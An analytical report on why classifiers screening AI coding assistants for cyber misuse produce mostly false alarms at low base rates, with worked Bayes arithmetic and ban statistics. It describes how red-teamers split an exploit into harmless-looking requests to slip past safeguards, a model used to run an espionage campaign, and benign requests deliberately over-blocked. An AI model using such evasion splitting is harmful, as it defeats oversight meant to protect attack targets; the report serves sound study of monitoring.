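# Base rates and the limits of screening coding requests for malicious intent

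## How coding requests are screened and how errors are counted

AI coding assistants are programs that write, edit and run software on a user's instructions. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Others, such as the code editor Cursor, pass users' requests on to models from several companies. An assistant that can find and fix a security flaw can also help someone exploit it, so the companies screen what people ask for. They do much of this with classifiers, automated systems that label an exchange acceptable or suspect. Nearly all the traffic comes from people who just want their code to work. How often a flag is right therefore depends on the quality of the classifier and, more than most people expect, on how rare misuse is.

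Help with cyberattacks is the main worry. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations, with the model carrying out most of the operation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns by September 2026. The models have also become better at the work. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the company's internal risk scale. OpenAI has since rated a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, as "Critical". Companies run classifiers for biology too, but intruders do many of the same things a coding assistant ordinarily does, such as reading code, looking for bugs and running commands.

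### What counts as malicious

In this report, a coding request has malicious intent if the person making it means to use the result against people or systems without authorisation. The wording of the request may not show this. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own network, can type the same request as a criminal attacker. In describing the safeguards on its Fable models, Anthropic says the difference depends on context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Security professionals call such requests dual-use because the answer is useful to both defenders and attackers.

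A classifier cannot observe a requester's intent, so developers train it to detect kinds of activity and hope that activity tracks intent closely enough. Anthropic sorts these activities into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of its strongest model that September, defines recall as the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flag. "Harmful" there includes exploit development and penetration testing, which Anthropic elsewhere describes as part of the daily work of security professionals. Stopping a hired tester therefore counts as a success by the company's measure, though it would be a false alarm if errors were counted by intent. Counting by intent makes every screen look worse, but it is the right way to judge what a flag reveals about the person who triggered it.

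### One request, from prompt to verdict

In April 2026 a programmer asked Claude Code to help find interesting patterns in some new configuration options for git hooks. Git hooks are small scripts that the version-control tool git runs automatically at set moments, such as when someone saves a change. The programmer got an error message that the request had "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content", and described the incident in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026). Nothing in the request as described involves attacking anyone. The request may have been blocked because hooks run code without anyone asking for it, which an intruder could use to keep access to a system.

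A coding assistant sends the model the user's message along with the conversation so far, and often the contents of files and the output of commands. According to a reply on Cursor's support forum, in the thread *Request blocked by Anthropic*, Anthropic's filter checks the whole chat context and codebase, so "even harmless messages can sometimes ...". This is not the best evidence, since it is one company describing another company's filter, but it would explain many puzzling blocks. For example, a request to move a button might be blocked because the user is working in a folder full of exploit code.

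Training a model to refuse malicious requests is one safeguard. For codex-1, the first Codex model, OpenAI generated synthetic prompts, code snippets and environment configurations around malware scenarios, then trained the model to refuse the high-risk ones. OpenAI gave later models similar training against clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. Refusals of this kind seem to affect few legitimate users. On a test of sensitive but legitimate prompts, with the extra classifiers switched off, Fable 5.1 declined none through Anthropic's programming interface and 0.34% on the claude.ai website. On the matching set of harmful prompts, it gave a harmless response 94.67% and 99.53% of the time, respectively. Both tests used single prompts spread over 16 policy areas, so the results may not apply to long coding sessions.

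The git-hook user received an API error rather than a refusal written by the model, which suggests a separate classifier was involved. Fable 5.1's classifier screen has two stages. An activation probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal states as it runs, screens all traffic and escalates whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model, trained for this task, then examines the escalated traffic, and the results from both stages determine whether to block the conversation. The screen covers the model's output as well as the user's input. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that trigger when someone requests a potentially harmful cyber task or when the model starts producing output for one. OpenAI's interface can also return an error to some customers in the middle of a reply.

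Most requests simply go through. For the rest, an outright block is only one of the possible results. Fable usually responds to a flag with a fallback, meaning that an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the newer Fable 5.2 still does this for cybersecurity. The loss to a wrongly flagged user is then one of quality. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives some idea of its size: on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Claude Code with Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable answered itself and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus. (The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough guide.)

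OpenAI's Codex holds the reply while an additional automated check runs, and offers the user a faster, weaker model in the meantime. If the reply does not pass, the user sees a notice that the content can't be shown. OpenAI says this notice does not by itself mean the company has found a policy violation.

Screening continues after the model has answered. Zhang and colleagues describe a method in which a short added instruction has Claude assess the conversation it has just had and score its priority for human review. At a 1% false positive rate, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% measures agreement between two classifiers, so the share of truly malicious conversations that either one catches could be quite different. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporarily suspending a user's access once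 suspicious activity passes set thresholds.

### Requests, sessions and accounts

An error rate can be a share of requests, sessions or accounts, and companies do not all count the same unit. A request is a single call to the model, with all the context sent with it, and the reply. A session is one continuous piece of work, often made of many requests, replies and tool calls. An account covers everything a customer does over weeks or months, and the customer may be a whole firm. In OpenAI's scheme, the whole organisation can lose access if it does not supply a separate identifier for each user.

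If a screen wrongly flags one benign request in a thousand and its errors are independent, a benign session of 50 requests has a probability of 0.999 to the 50th power, or about 95.1%, of receiving no flags. The same screen therefore has a false positive rate of 0.1% by request and 4.9% by session. If each account has 20 such sessions, 63% of innocent accounts will receive at least one flag.

The share of attackers caught rises in the same way. If a malicious session contains ten requests that show signs of malicious intent, and the screen catches each one 20% of the time, it catches at least one request in 89% of such sessions.

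Errors within a session are probably not independent, however. A filter that reads the whole codebase will tend to repeat the same mistake on the same project. In the extreme case, where the requests in a session are either all flagged or all cleared, the false positive rate by session falls back to 0.1%, but the innocent users who are flagged have every request in that session fail. A malware analyst and a web designer using the same product may therefore face very different error rates.

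The base rate, the share of cases that are malicious before any screening, also depends on what counts as a case. Suppose there are a million sessions of 50 requests each, and 100 of those sessions are malicious, with five incriminating requests in each. The base rate is then 1 in 10,000 by session and 1 in 100,000 by request (500 in 50 million). If the 100 malicious sessions all come from ten accounts, and the average account has 20 sessions, the base rate by account is 1 in 5,000 (10 in 50,000).

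Some attacks can hardly be recognized from a single request. Trajectory Labs, one of the firms that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, made progress on some tasks by splitting them into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. In one case, aimed at the Log4Shell vulnerability of 2021, the testers had Fable write components as separate, harmless-looking jobs in fresh conversations, while a weaker model wrote the part that pointed the attack at its target. A reviewer who saw only one of the component requests would have had no reason to object. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic explained that it keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. In November 2026 it opened a public beta of a version for business customers who keep their conversation data in their own cloud, which Kovacs (2026) describes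 in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of them malicious, and the screen flags 90% of the malicious sessions and 1% of the benign ones. The 100 is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not an estimate.

| | Malicious sessions | Benign sessions | All sessions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
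| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious cases that the screen flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags, 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Each is calculated from a single column of the table, so neither depends on the ratio of malicious to benign cases. Precision is calculated from the top row instead, as the share of flagged cases that are malicious, 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the screen flags, 10,089 in a million, or about 1%.

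Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is close to useless for this purpose. The screen in the table classifies about 99.0% of sessions correctly, but a screen that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, about 99.99%.

Anthropic blocks some benign requests on purpose, so the false positive cell needs a careful definition. It sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it calls this band of requests a safety margin. For Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. The system card for Fable 5.1 describes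 false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", which seems to leave out the margin. Anthropic's earlier account of the same safeguards counts any benign prompt that gets blocked. This wider definition fits the table, because the block affected the git-hook user in the same way whether it was a mistake or a policy.

The flag rate is the easiest of these measures for a company to publish, since it only has to count flags. It would have to establish who was behind the flagged sessions to measure precision, and find the attackers it missed to measure recall. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that also includes flags for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. If misuse is rare, nearly all sessions are benign, so the false positive rate by session cannot have been much above 5%. But the figure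 doesn't determine precision, because a 5% flag rate is compatible with catching every attacker or none.

A lower flag rate is an improvement only if screening still catches as many malicious sessions. Pogorelec reports that cybersecurity blocks in early testing fell by about 60% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. If the flags in the table fell by the same proportion and still included all 90 malicious sessions, about 4,036 flags would remain and precision would rise from 0.9% to 2.2%. About 6,000 fewer benign sessions would be flagged, but roughly 98% of the remaining flags would still be wrong.

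The original screen correctly clears 99% of benign sessions, but about 99% of the sessions it flags are also benign. Its 9,999 false positives are a small share of the 999,900 benign sessions but nearly all of the 10,089 flagged ones. Bayes's rule relates these two error rates in general, so it can show how good a classifier would have to be before most of its flags were right.

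## How rarity limits precision

Bayes's rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and its simplest form uses odds. A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 9,999 that a session is malicious. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

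The rule follows from counting. The number of flagged malicious sessions is the number of malicious sessions times recall, and the number of flagged benign sessions is the number of benign sessions times the false positive rate. Dividing the first count by the second gives the odds that a flagged session is malicious. In the example of a million sessions, the screen flagged 90% of the malicious sessions and 1% of the benign ones, so its likelihood ratio is 90. A flag therefore raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 90:9,999, or about 1:111, which is a precision of 0.9%.

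That flag is fairly strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of misuse by 90, but those odds were very low to begin with. People find precision hard to work out in any notation, though counts seem to help. In a randomised trial, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 36.2% of medical and psychology students got the precision of a test right when given counts, compared with 21.6% when given odds and likelihood ratios.

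The base rate, recall and false positive rate must all refer to the same unit. Combining a per-request false positive rate with a per-session base rate gives a meaningless estimate of precision.

### Precision at different base rates

The base rate of misuse is uncertain, so it makes sense to try several values. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for defences against deception in general, because base rates are rarely known precisely. The table below gives the precision of a screen with 90% recall, with the share of correct flags in brackets.

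| Base rate | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate | 0.01% false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% (1 in 12) | 47% (about 1 in 2) | 90% (9 in 10) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% (1 in 112) | 8.3% (1 in 12) | 47% (about 1 in 2) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% (1 in 1,112) | 0.9% (1 in 112) | 8.3% (1 in 12) |

The same values recur along the diagonals because making misuse ten times rarer lowers precision as much as making the false positive rate ten times higher. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong even if the screen wrongly flags only one benign session in a thousand.

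Precision is 50% when the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate, equals the odds against misuse. When misuse is rare, the false positive rate must therefore be roughly recall times the base rate. With 90% recall and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 0.009%, or nine of every 100,000 benign sessions. Reaching 90% precision would require one-ninth of that rate, about one in 100,000.

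Better recall barely improves precision. The screen in the middle of the table has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a precision of 8.3%. Catching every malicious session instead of 90% of them would raise its precision to 9.1%, whereas halving its false positive rate at 90% recall would raise it to 15%.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives the minimum likelihood ratio that any classifier, whether a neural network or a human judge, needs to reach a given precision at a given base rate. The paper examines software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested for a violent crime before trial. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, but published evidence suggests that current tools achieve 2 to 6. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same precision would require a likelihood ratio of 9,999.

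Developers often respond to a disappointing classifier by recalibrating it, or rescaling its scores to match observed frequencies. Pollanen proves that this cannot improve precision if the rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, because each threshold on the old scores then has a matching threshold on the new ones that flags exactly the same cases. A stricter threshold can raise the likelihood ratio, but it also lets more malicious cases through.

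A precision near 50% is achievable where misuse is common enough. The Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository of Python software, regularly receives malicious uploads. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, with a threshold tuned for a 0.1% false positive rate. On an average day it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms, so its precision was 53%. Nobody knows how many malicious packages it missed, so its recall and the base rate are unknown, but the calculation needs only their product, which is the share of all packages that the detector correctly flagged. That share was about 1 in 1,000, slightly more than the false positive rate. PyPI started its own scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of the number of false positives.

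### Earlier versions of the argument

Psychologists had described this problem by 1955, when Meehl and Rosen published *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, about tests that clinicians used to classify patients. They argued that a test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. If a condition is rare, a clinician who never diagnoses it will nearly always be right, and many tests are no more accurate. Meehl and Rosen complained that they could seldom check whether a test met this standard, because base rates were "virtually never reported".

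They had also noticed that their colleagues tended to treat the probability of a sign given a diagnosis as if it were the probability of the diagnosis given the sign, a mistake that *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* later tested. Anyone who reads "catches 90% of attacks" as "90% of flags are attacks" is making the same mistake.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the argument to computer security. Intrusion detection systems search a computer network's records for signs of a break-in. The paper uses a small hypothetical site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, which produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. The site suffers two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in 1,000,000 records, or 2 in 100,000.

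If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are correct. With a more realistic recall of 70%, 58% are correct. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson treats each group of ten records as one event, so in this last case one security officer, who also has other duties, receives about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. The detector is therefore limited much more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

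Axelsson doubted that even 50% precision would be enough in practice. Research on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. This worry applies to the people who review flagged conversations at an AI company, but less to an automatic block, which doesn't depend on anyone continuing to trust the warnings.

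Several of the detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for the imagined site. A few came close to the target, but only in tests that might not reflect real networks. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was an assumption. The ten-record unit was also partly a convenience, and the figures would differ for a detector that judged a user's behaviour over weeks.

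More than twenty years later, Stamp (2022) encountered the problem in practice in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*. Attackers often "live off the land", meaning they use programs already installed on a victim's computer, so their commands look much like an administrator's. Stamp trained models to recognise malicious commands to 16 such Windows programs. On test data, the models' average precision was 99.8% and their average recall was 99.0%. On a virtual machine, they detected all 83 malicious commands, though some of these came from the training data. Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, detected eight of the 83.

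Stamp then ran the models on a live stream of commands from many clients' machines, and they produced far more false positives than expected. The paper attributes this to the base rate. It advises against letting any such detector raise alerts directly, or at least without further filtering, and concludes that human analysts will remain necessary.

The base rate probably explains only part of the result. It determines what share of the alerts are false, but the number of false alerts depends on how many benign commands there are and how often the models misjudge them. Stamp does not report the number of false positives, so readers cannot tell whether the false positive rate was also higher on live data, as it can be. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. One detector, with its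 threshold set to flag 5% of a curated set of benign prompts, flagged between about 12% and 27% of benign prompts from real users, depending on the model.

Detectors of malicious commands have improved since Stamp's test. On a validation set, *SENTINEL* (2026) catches 81.8% of malicious commands at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but this result has not yet been shown on data at the scale of a large company. At those rates, its precision would be 7.6% if one command in 10,000 were malicious.

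Meehl and Rosen's complaint about unreported base rates still holds in a modified form. Researchers now usually report how many attacks their test sets contain, but the share is very different from what a working system would encounter. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that are under an attacker's control or behaving abnormally. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

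Abbasi and colleagues then calculated how their own detector would perform if 2% of sessions were attacks. It was good at ranking attacks above benign sessions, but its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. Changing only the proportion of difficult cases among the benign sessions moved that precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. A base rate of 2% is also high compared with those in the table above. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) includes lower base rates in its results for a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text for a model to read. That detector's precision falls from 89% when one case in ten is an attack to 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000.

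### A ceiling from the flag rate

These calculations need the classifier's error rates, and a company may not publish them. An outsider who knows only how much traffic a company flags can still put an upper limit on precision. A screen cannot correctly flag more malicious sessions than there are, so its precision cannot exceed the number of malicious sessions divided by the number of flagged ones. Dividing both numbers by the total traffic gives:

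precision ≤ base rate ÷ flag rate

Precision equals this ceiling multiplied by recall, so a screen reaches the ceiling only if it catches every malicious session. In the running example, the ceiling is 100 divided by 10,089, or 0.99%, and the precision is 0.89%.

The ceiling holds however good the classifier is. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a screen that flags 1% of sessions cannot have a precision above 1%. If Fable 5's flag rate at launch was close to the 5% that Anthropic gave as an upper limit, and one session in 1,000 was malicious, at most 2% of the flags were right. (A lower flag rate would raise that limit. The base rate would also have to cover every kind of misuse that the safeguards flag, not only cyberattacks.)

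The same inequality can test a claim about precision. A company that flags 5% of its sessions and believes that half of those flags are right must believe that at least 2.5% of all its sessions are malicious. More generally, a screen can reach 50% precision only if it flags no more than twice as many sessions as are malicious. When the base rate is higher than the flag rate, the ceiling on precision exceeds 100% and so does not limit it.

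### Repeated checks

A coding session gives a screen many chances to be wrong. If the screen wrongly flags a share f of benign requests, and its errors are independent, then the share of benign sessions with at least one flag after n requests is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false positive rate of 0.1% per request, the screen flags 4.9% of benign sessions of 50 requests and 9.5% of those of 100. As long as this share is small, it is only slightly less than the number of requests times the false positive rate, which gives 10% for 100 requests. To flag only 0.1% of benign 100-request sessions, the screen would need a false positive rate of about 0.001% per request, or one in 100,000.

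Recall per session also rises with repeated checks, but it cannot exceed 100%. If the same screen catches 20% of incriminating requests, its likelihood ratio per request is 200. In a session with ten incriminating requests, as in the earlier example, it has an 89% chance of flagging the session. It also flags 9.5% of benign sessions, so its likelihood ratio per session is only about 9. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 sessions, precision is 0.09%. In even longer sessions, the screen would eventually flag nearly everyone, so a flag would be almost no evidence of malicious intent.

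The formula also applies when several classifiers check the same exchange. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses it to combine the false positives of an input classifier and an output classifier, but warns that the assumption of independence often fails. For example, classifiers built from the same family of models tend to miss the same attacks, and an input in a language that one classifier cannot process may get past the other as well.

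False alarms cluster in the same way, which can greatly change the results by session. Suppose that 99% of benign sessions never trigger the screen, while the remaining 1% involve code that resembles an attack, and the screen flags 10% of the requests in those sessions. The average false positive rate by request is still 0.1%, but after 100 requests the screen has flagged about 1% of benign sessions, instead of the 9.5% it would have flagged if every session had the same rate. The total number of flags is the same, but they fall on about a tenth as many people, each of whom gets about ten. Precision by session improves, but the product becomes close to unusable for anyone whose ordinary work looks suspicious.

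Correlation also affects the malicious sessions. If a screen misses an attacker's first incriminating request because it cannot detect the technique, it will probably miss the other nine. In the extreme case, where it flags either all ten or none, recall by session is 20% instead of 89%. A company that assumed independence would therefore overestimate both how many innocent sessions it flags and how many attackers it catches.

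### When a flag is worth acting on

Low precision does not by itself make a screen a bad idea. Let p be the precision, B the harm averted by acting on a malicious case, and C the cost of acting on a benign one. The average flag then brings a benefit of p × B and a cost of (1 − p) × C. Acting pays when the benefit is larger, which is when:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is 1,000 times C, the threshold is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The precision of the screen in the running example is well above that. Although 99% of its 10,089 flags are wrong, acting on all of them prevents 90 × 1,000 = 90,000 units of harm and causes 9,999. If misuse were ten times rarer, acting on the same screen's flags would prevent 9,000 units of harm and cause about 10,000, because its precision would be just below the threshold.

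Meehl and Rosen's standard is the special case in which B equals C, because they counted correct decisions and gave every error the same weight. By that standard, using a test is better than flagging nobody only if more than 50% of its flags are right. That threshold is too strict for a screen against cyberattacks if a successful attack does far more damage than a wrongly refused request.

The ratio of B to C is harder to estimate. A serious intrusion can cost a company millions, while a wrongly blocked programmer may lose a few minutes, so a ratio of 1,000 could be much too low. But B is only the harm that the block prevents, which may be much less than the harm of the attack, because a blocked attacker may lose only a little time rewording the request or taking it to another company's model. C can also be large if the person blocked is trying to fix a vulnerability before someone exploits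 it.

Both quantities also depend on what the company does with a flag. Falling back to a weaker model gives an innocent user somewhat worse output, while suspending an account could stop a whole firm's work. Each response therefore has its own threshold. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) makes a similar point about medicine, where a doctor can withhold treatment, treat, or test further. It derives one probability of disease above which testing is worthwhile, and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. By the same reasoning, a flag with 1% precision might justify a second automated check but would be far too weak to justify a ban.

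If people review the flags, the number of false alarms matters as well as their share. Montaruli and colleagues also tuned their detector to a 10% false positive rate for a company that used only 1,596 packages, which produced 1.24 false alarms a day, a few minutes' work. At the volume of a popular coding assistant, the same rate would overwhelm any team of reviewers. B also falls once reviewers stop taking flags seriously, as with Axelsson's tired operators.

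The extra flags a company adds by making a screen more sensitive must also meet the rule. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall in the running example from 90% to 92% and the false positive rate from 1% to 3%. Overall precision is then 0.31%, still well above the 0.1% minimum. But the change adds two malicious sessions and 19,998 benign ones, so the precision of the new flags is only 0.01%. They do about ten times as much harm as they prevent, and the company would do better to keep the original threshold. Anthropic's safety margin consists of extra flags like these, and whether it is worth having depends on how many malicious requests fall inside it.

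## How many coding requests are malicious

No AI company appears to have published the share of its coding traffic that is malicious, and no public study of real coding traffic seems to report one either. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes monitoring the company's traffic "to understand the prevalence of particular harms" but gives no figure. Outsiders have to guess the share from ban counts, case reports and user numbers, which nobody collected for this purpose, and the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

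### Banned accounts

The biggest published numbers are for banned accounts. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as in the previous half-year.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
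| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

The older ban counts come from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions of Anthropic's transparency page. The number of appeals for late 2025 comes secondhand from No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts.

These counts are a very poor measure of cyberattacks. The 2026 total covers breaches of the usage policy, the consumer and commercial terms, and the rules on which countries Anthropic serves, and Anthropic does not split it by reason. The usage policy itself covers fraud, spam and much else besides cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban in itself, so the total can include people banned only for their location.

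The size of the total also suggests that few of these accounts belonged to attackers. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* includes a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users, roughly 17 million people, will use Claude in 2026. Claude has many users elsewhere, but 11.4 million bans in six months is far too many for most of the accounts to have been hackers'. Anthropic doesn't explain the jump, but bulk sign-ups by spammers or stricter enforcement by country could account for it. The definition may also have changed, since the two 2025 editions mention only breaches of the usage policy.

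Successful appeals give some idea of how many bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 of its 11.4 million bans, or 0.4%. That share is probably too low, since most banned users never appealed and many innocent people don't bother to. Anthropic granted 10.6% of the appeals it received, compared with 3.3% in the previous half-year. The 10.6% rate probably overstates mistakes among all bans, because a wrongly banned customer has more reason to appeal than a spammer with many accounts. Together, the two percentages give a range of 42,000 to 1.2 million mistaken bans.

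### Known cyber misuse

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% of them, or roughly 670, had misused Claude Code. Malware development was the most common activity, involving 560 of the 832 accounts.

The 832 are only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in that year. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to map onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The count is therefore a minimum for the misuse Anthropic caught, and so also for the misuse that occurred. It may also include a few people who meant no harm. Anthropic designed its risk score to be meaningful even when intent is unclear, for instance when a novice builds a working exploit by accident.

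Other companies publish less that can be counted. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but that total includes scams and influence operations. One of the report's cyber cases, which OpenAI has republished separately, was a cluster of accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and scripting against targets including Taiwan's semiconductor sector. OpenAI's reports from June and October 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, each cover two influence operations.

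Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift towards the "industrial-scale application of generative models" by attackers. It draws partly on investigations of break-ins, which can show that attackers use AI but not what share of AI users are attackers. Google also reported that it had, for the first time, identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed AI had helped develop. Google says it disables malicious accounts on its Gemini models, but that statement doesn't say how many.

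A rate also needs a denominator, and the user numbers are patchy. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in early June 2026. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), says it had 20 million by late August. In October, 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) put Codex and ChatGPT for Work together at more than 40 million, though this number comes from an AI-generated summary.

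About a fifth of the June users were knowledge workers rather than developers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast. These workers mostly make reports, spreadsheets and presentations. If the number of attackers stayed constant while many more of them joined, the base rate would have fallen several-fold in a few months.

The evidence for Claude Code's user numbers is only indirect. According to 虎嗅's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), Codex had fewer than a million weekly users in the first quarter of 2026, less than a quarter of Claude Code's number. If Claude Code had about 4 million weekly users, the 670 accounts amount to roughly 1 in 6,000. More people will have used the product over the year than in any one week, which would lower that rate, but the user base was probably smaller earlier in the year, which would raise it.

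### What the counts leave out

Counts of misuse include only what a company detects, so a company with poor detection will appear to have little misuse. Trends are just as hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts from the first half of the year they studied as medium risk or higher, and 56% of those from the second half. They concede that better detection may explain part of the rise.

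Threat reports are also selective. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The company describes them as the most notable and novel activity it found and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". An analyst who extrapolated from them would overestimate the average attacker's skill and learn almost nothing about the number of attackers.

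Accounts are also an awkward unit to count. In one of those cases, criminals stole a company's Anthropic API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Because the account belonged to a victim, there is no good way to classify it in a count of malicious accounts. A single attacker may also hold many accounts or spread the work over several providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Each provider then sees only part of the operation, and that part may look harmless.

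Counting requests instead of accounts has the opposite problem, because automation lets one attacker dominate the count. A Russian espionage group in the same Anthropic report had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. An automated attack that sends one request every ten seconds for three weeks would make about 181,000 requests. If an ordinary account makes 20 sessions of 50 requests, that equals the requests from 181 ordinary accounts. The base rate by request could therefore rise or fall sharply when a single campaign starts or stops.

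Finally, screening changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it investigated, and points to their safeguards as an explanation. Attackers may have tried Fable, been blocked and gone back to older models, or Anthropic may have missed some of them. Either way, a company cannot observe the base rate before screening on a product that already has a screen.

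### Working back from the flag rate

A company that knows its classifier's error rates might hope to calculate the base rate from the number of flags. Some flags fall on malicious sessions and the rest on benign ones, so:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test:

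base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

The top line removes the flags that would occur if nobody were malicious, and dividing by the bottom line allows for the malicious sessions that the screen misses. In the running example, with a flag rate of 1.0089%, a false positive rate of 1% and recall of 90%, the formula gives 0.0089 ÷ 89, or 0.01%, which matches the true rate of 1 in 10,000. But the estimate depends on a difference of only 0.0089 percentage points, so overestimating the false positive rate by 0.01 percentage points would make it negative.

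Real error rates are much less precise than that. For example, a screen might have a flag rate of 0.60%, recall of 90%, and a measured false positive rate of 0.56% ± 0.13 percentage points (its source is discussed with the other published error rates).

| False positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0.43% | 0.19% (about 1 in 530) |
| 0.56% | 0.045% (about 1 in 2,200) |
| 0.69% | −0.10% |

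A negative base rate is impossible, but the estimate comes out negative whenever the assumed false positive rate is higher than the flag rate. This means that the data are compatible with no misuse at all, and equally compatible with one malicious session in 530. By itself, the flag rate establishes little more than an upper limit. Even if every flag were right, a screen with 90% recall would imply a base rate of at most 0.67%.

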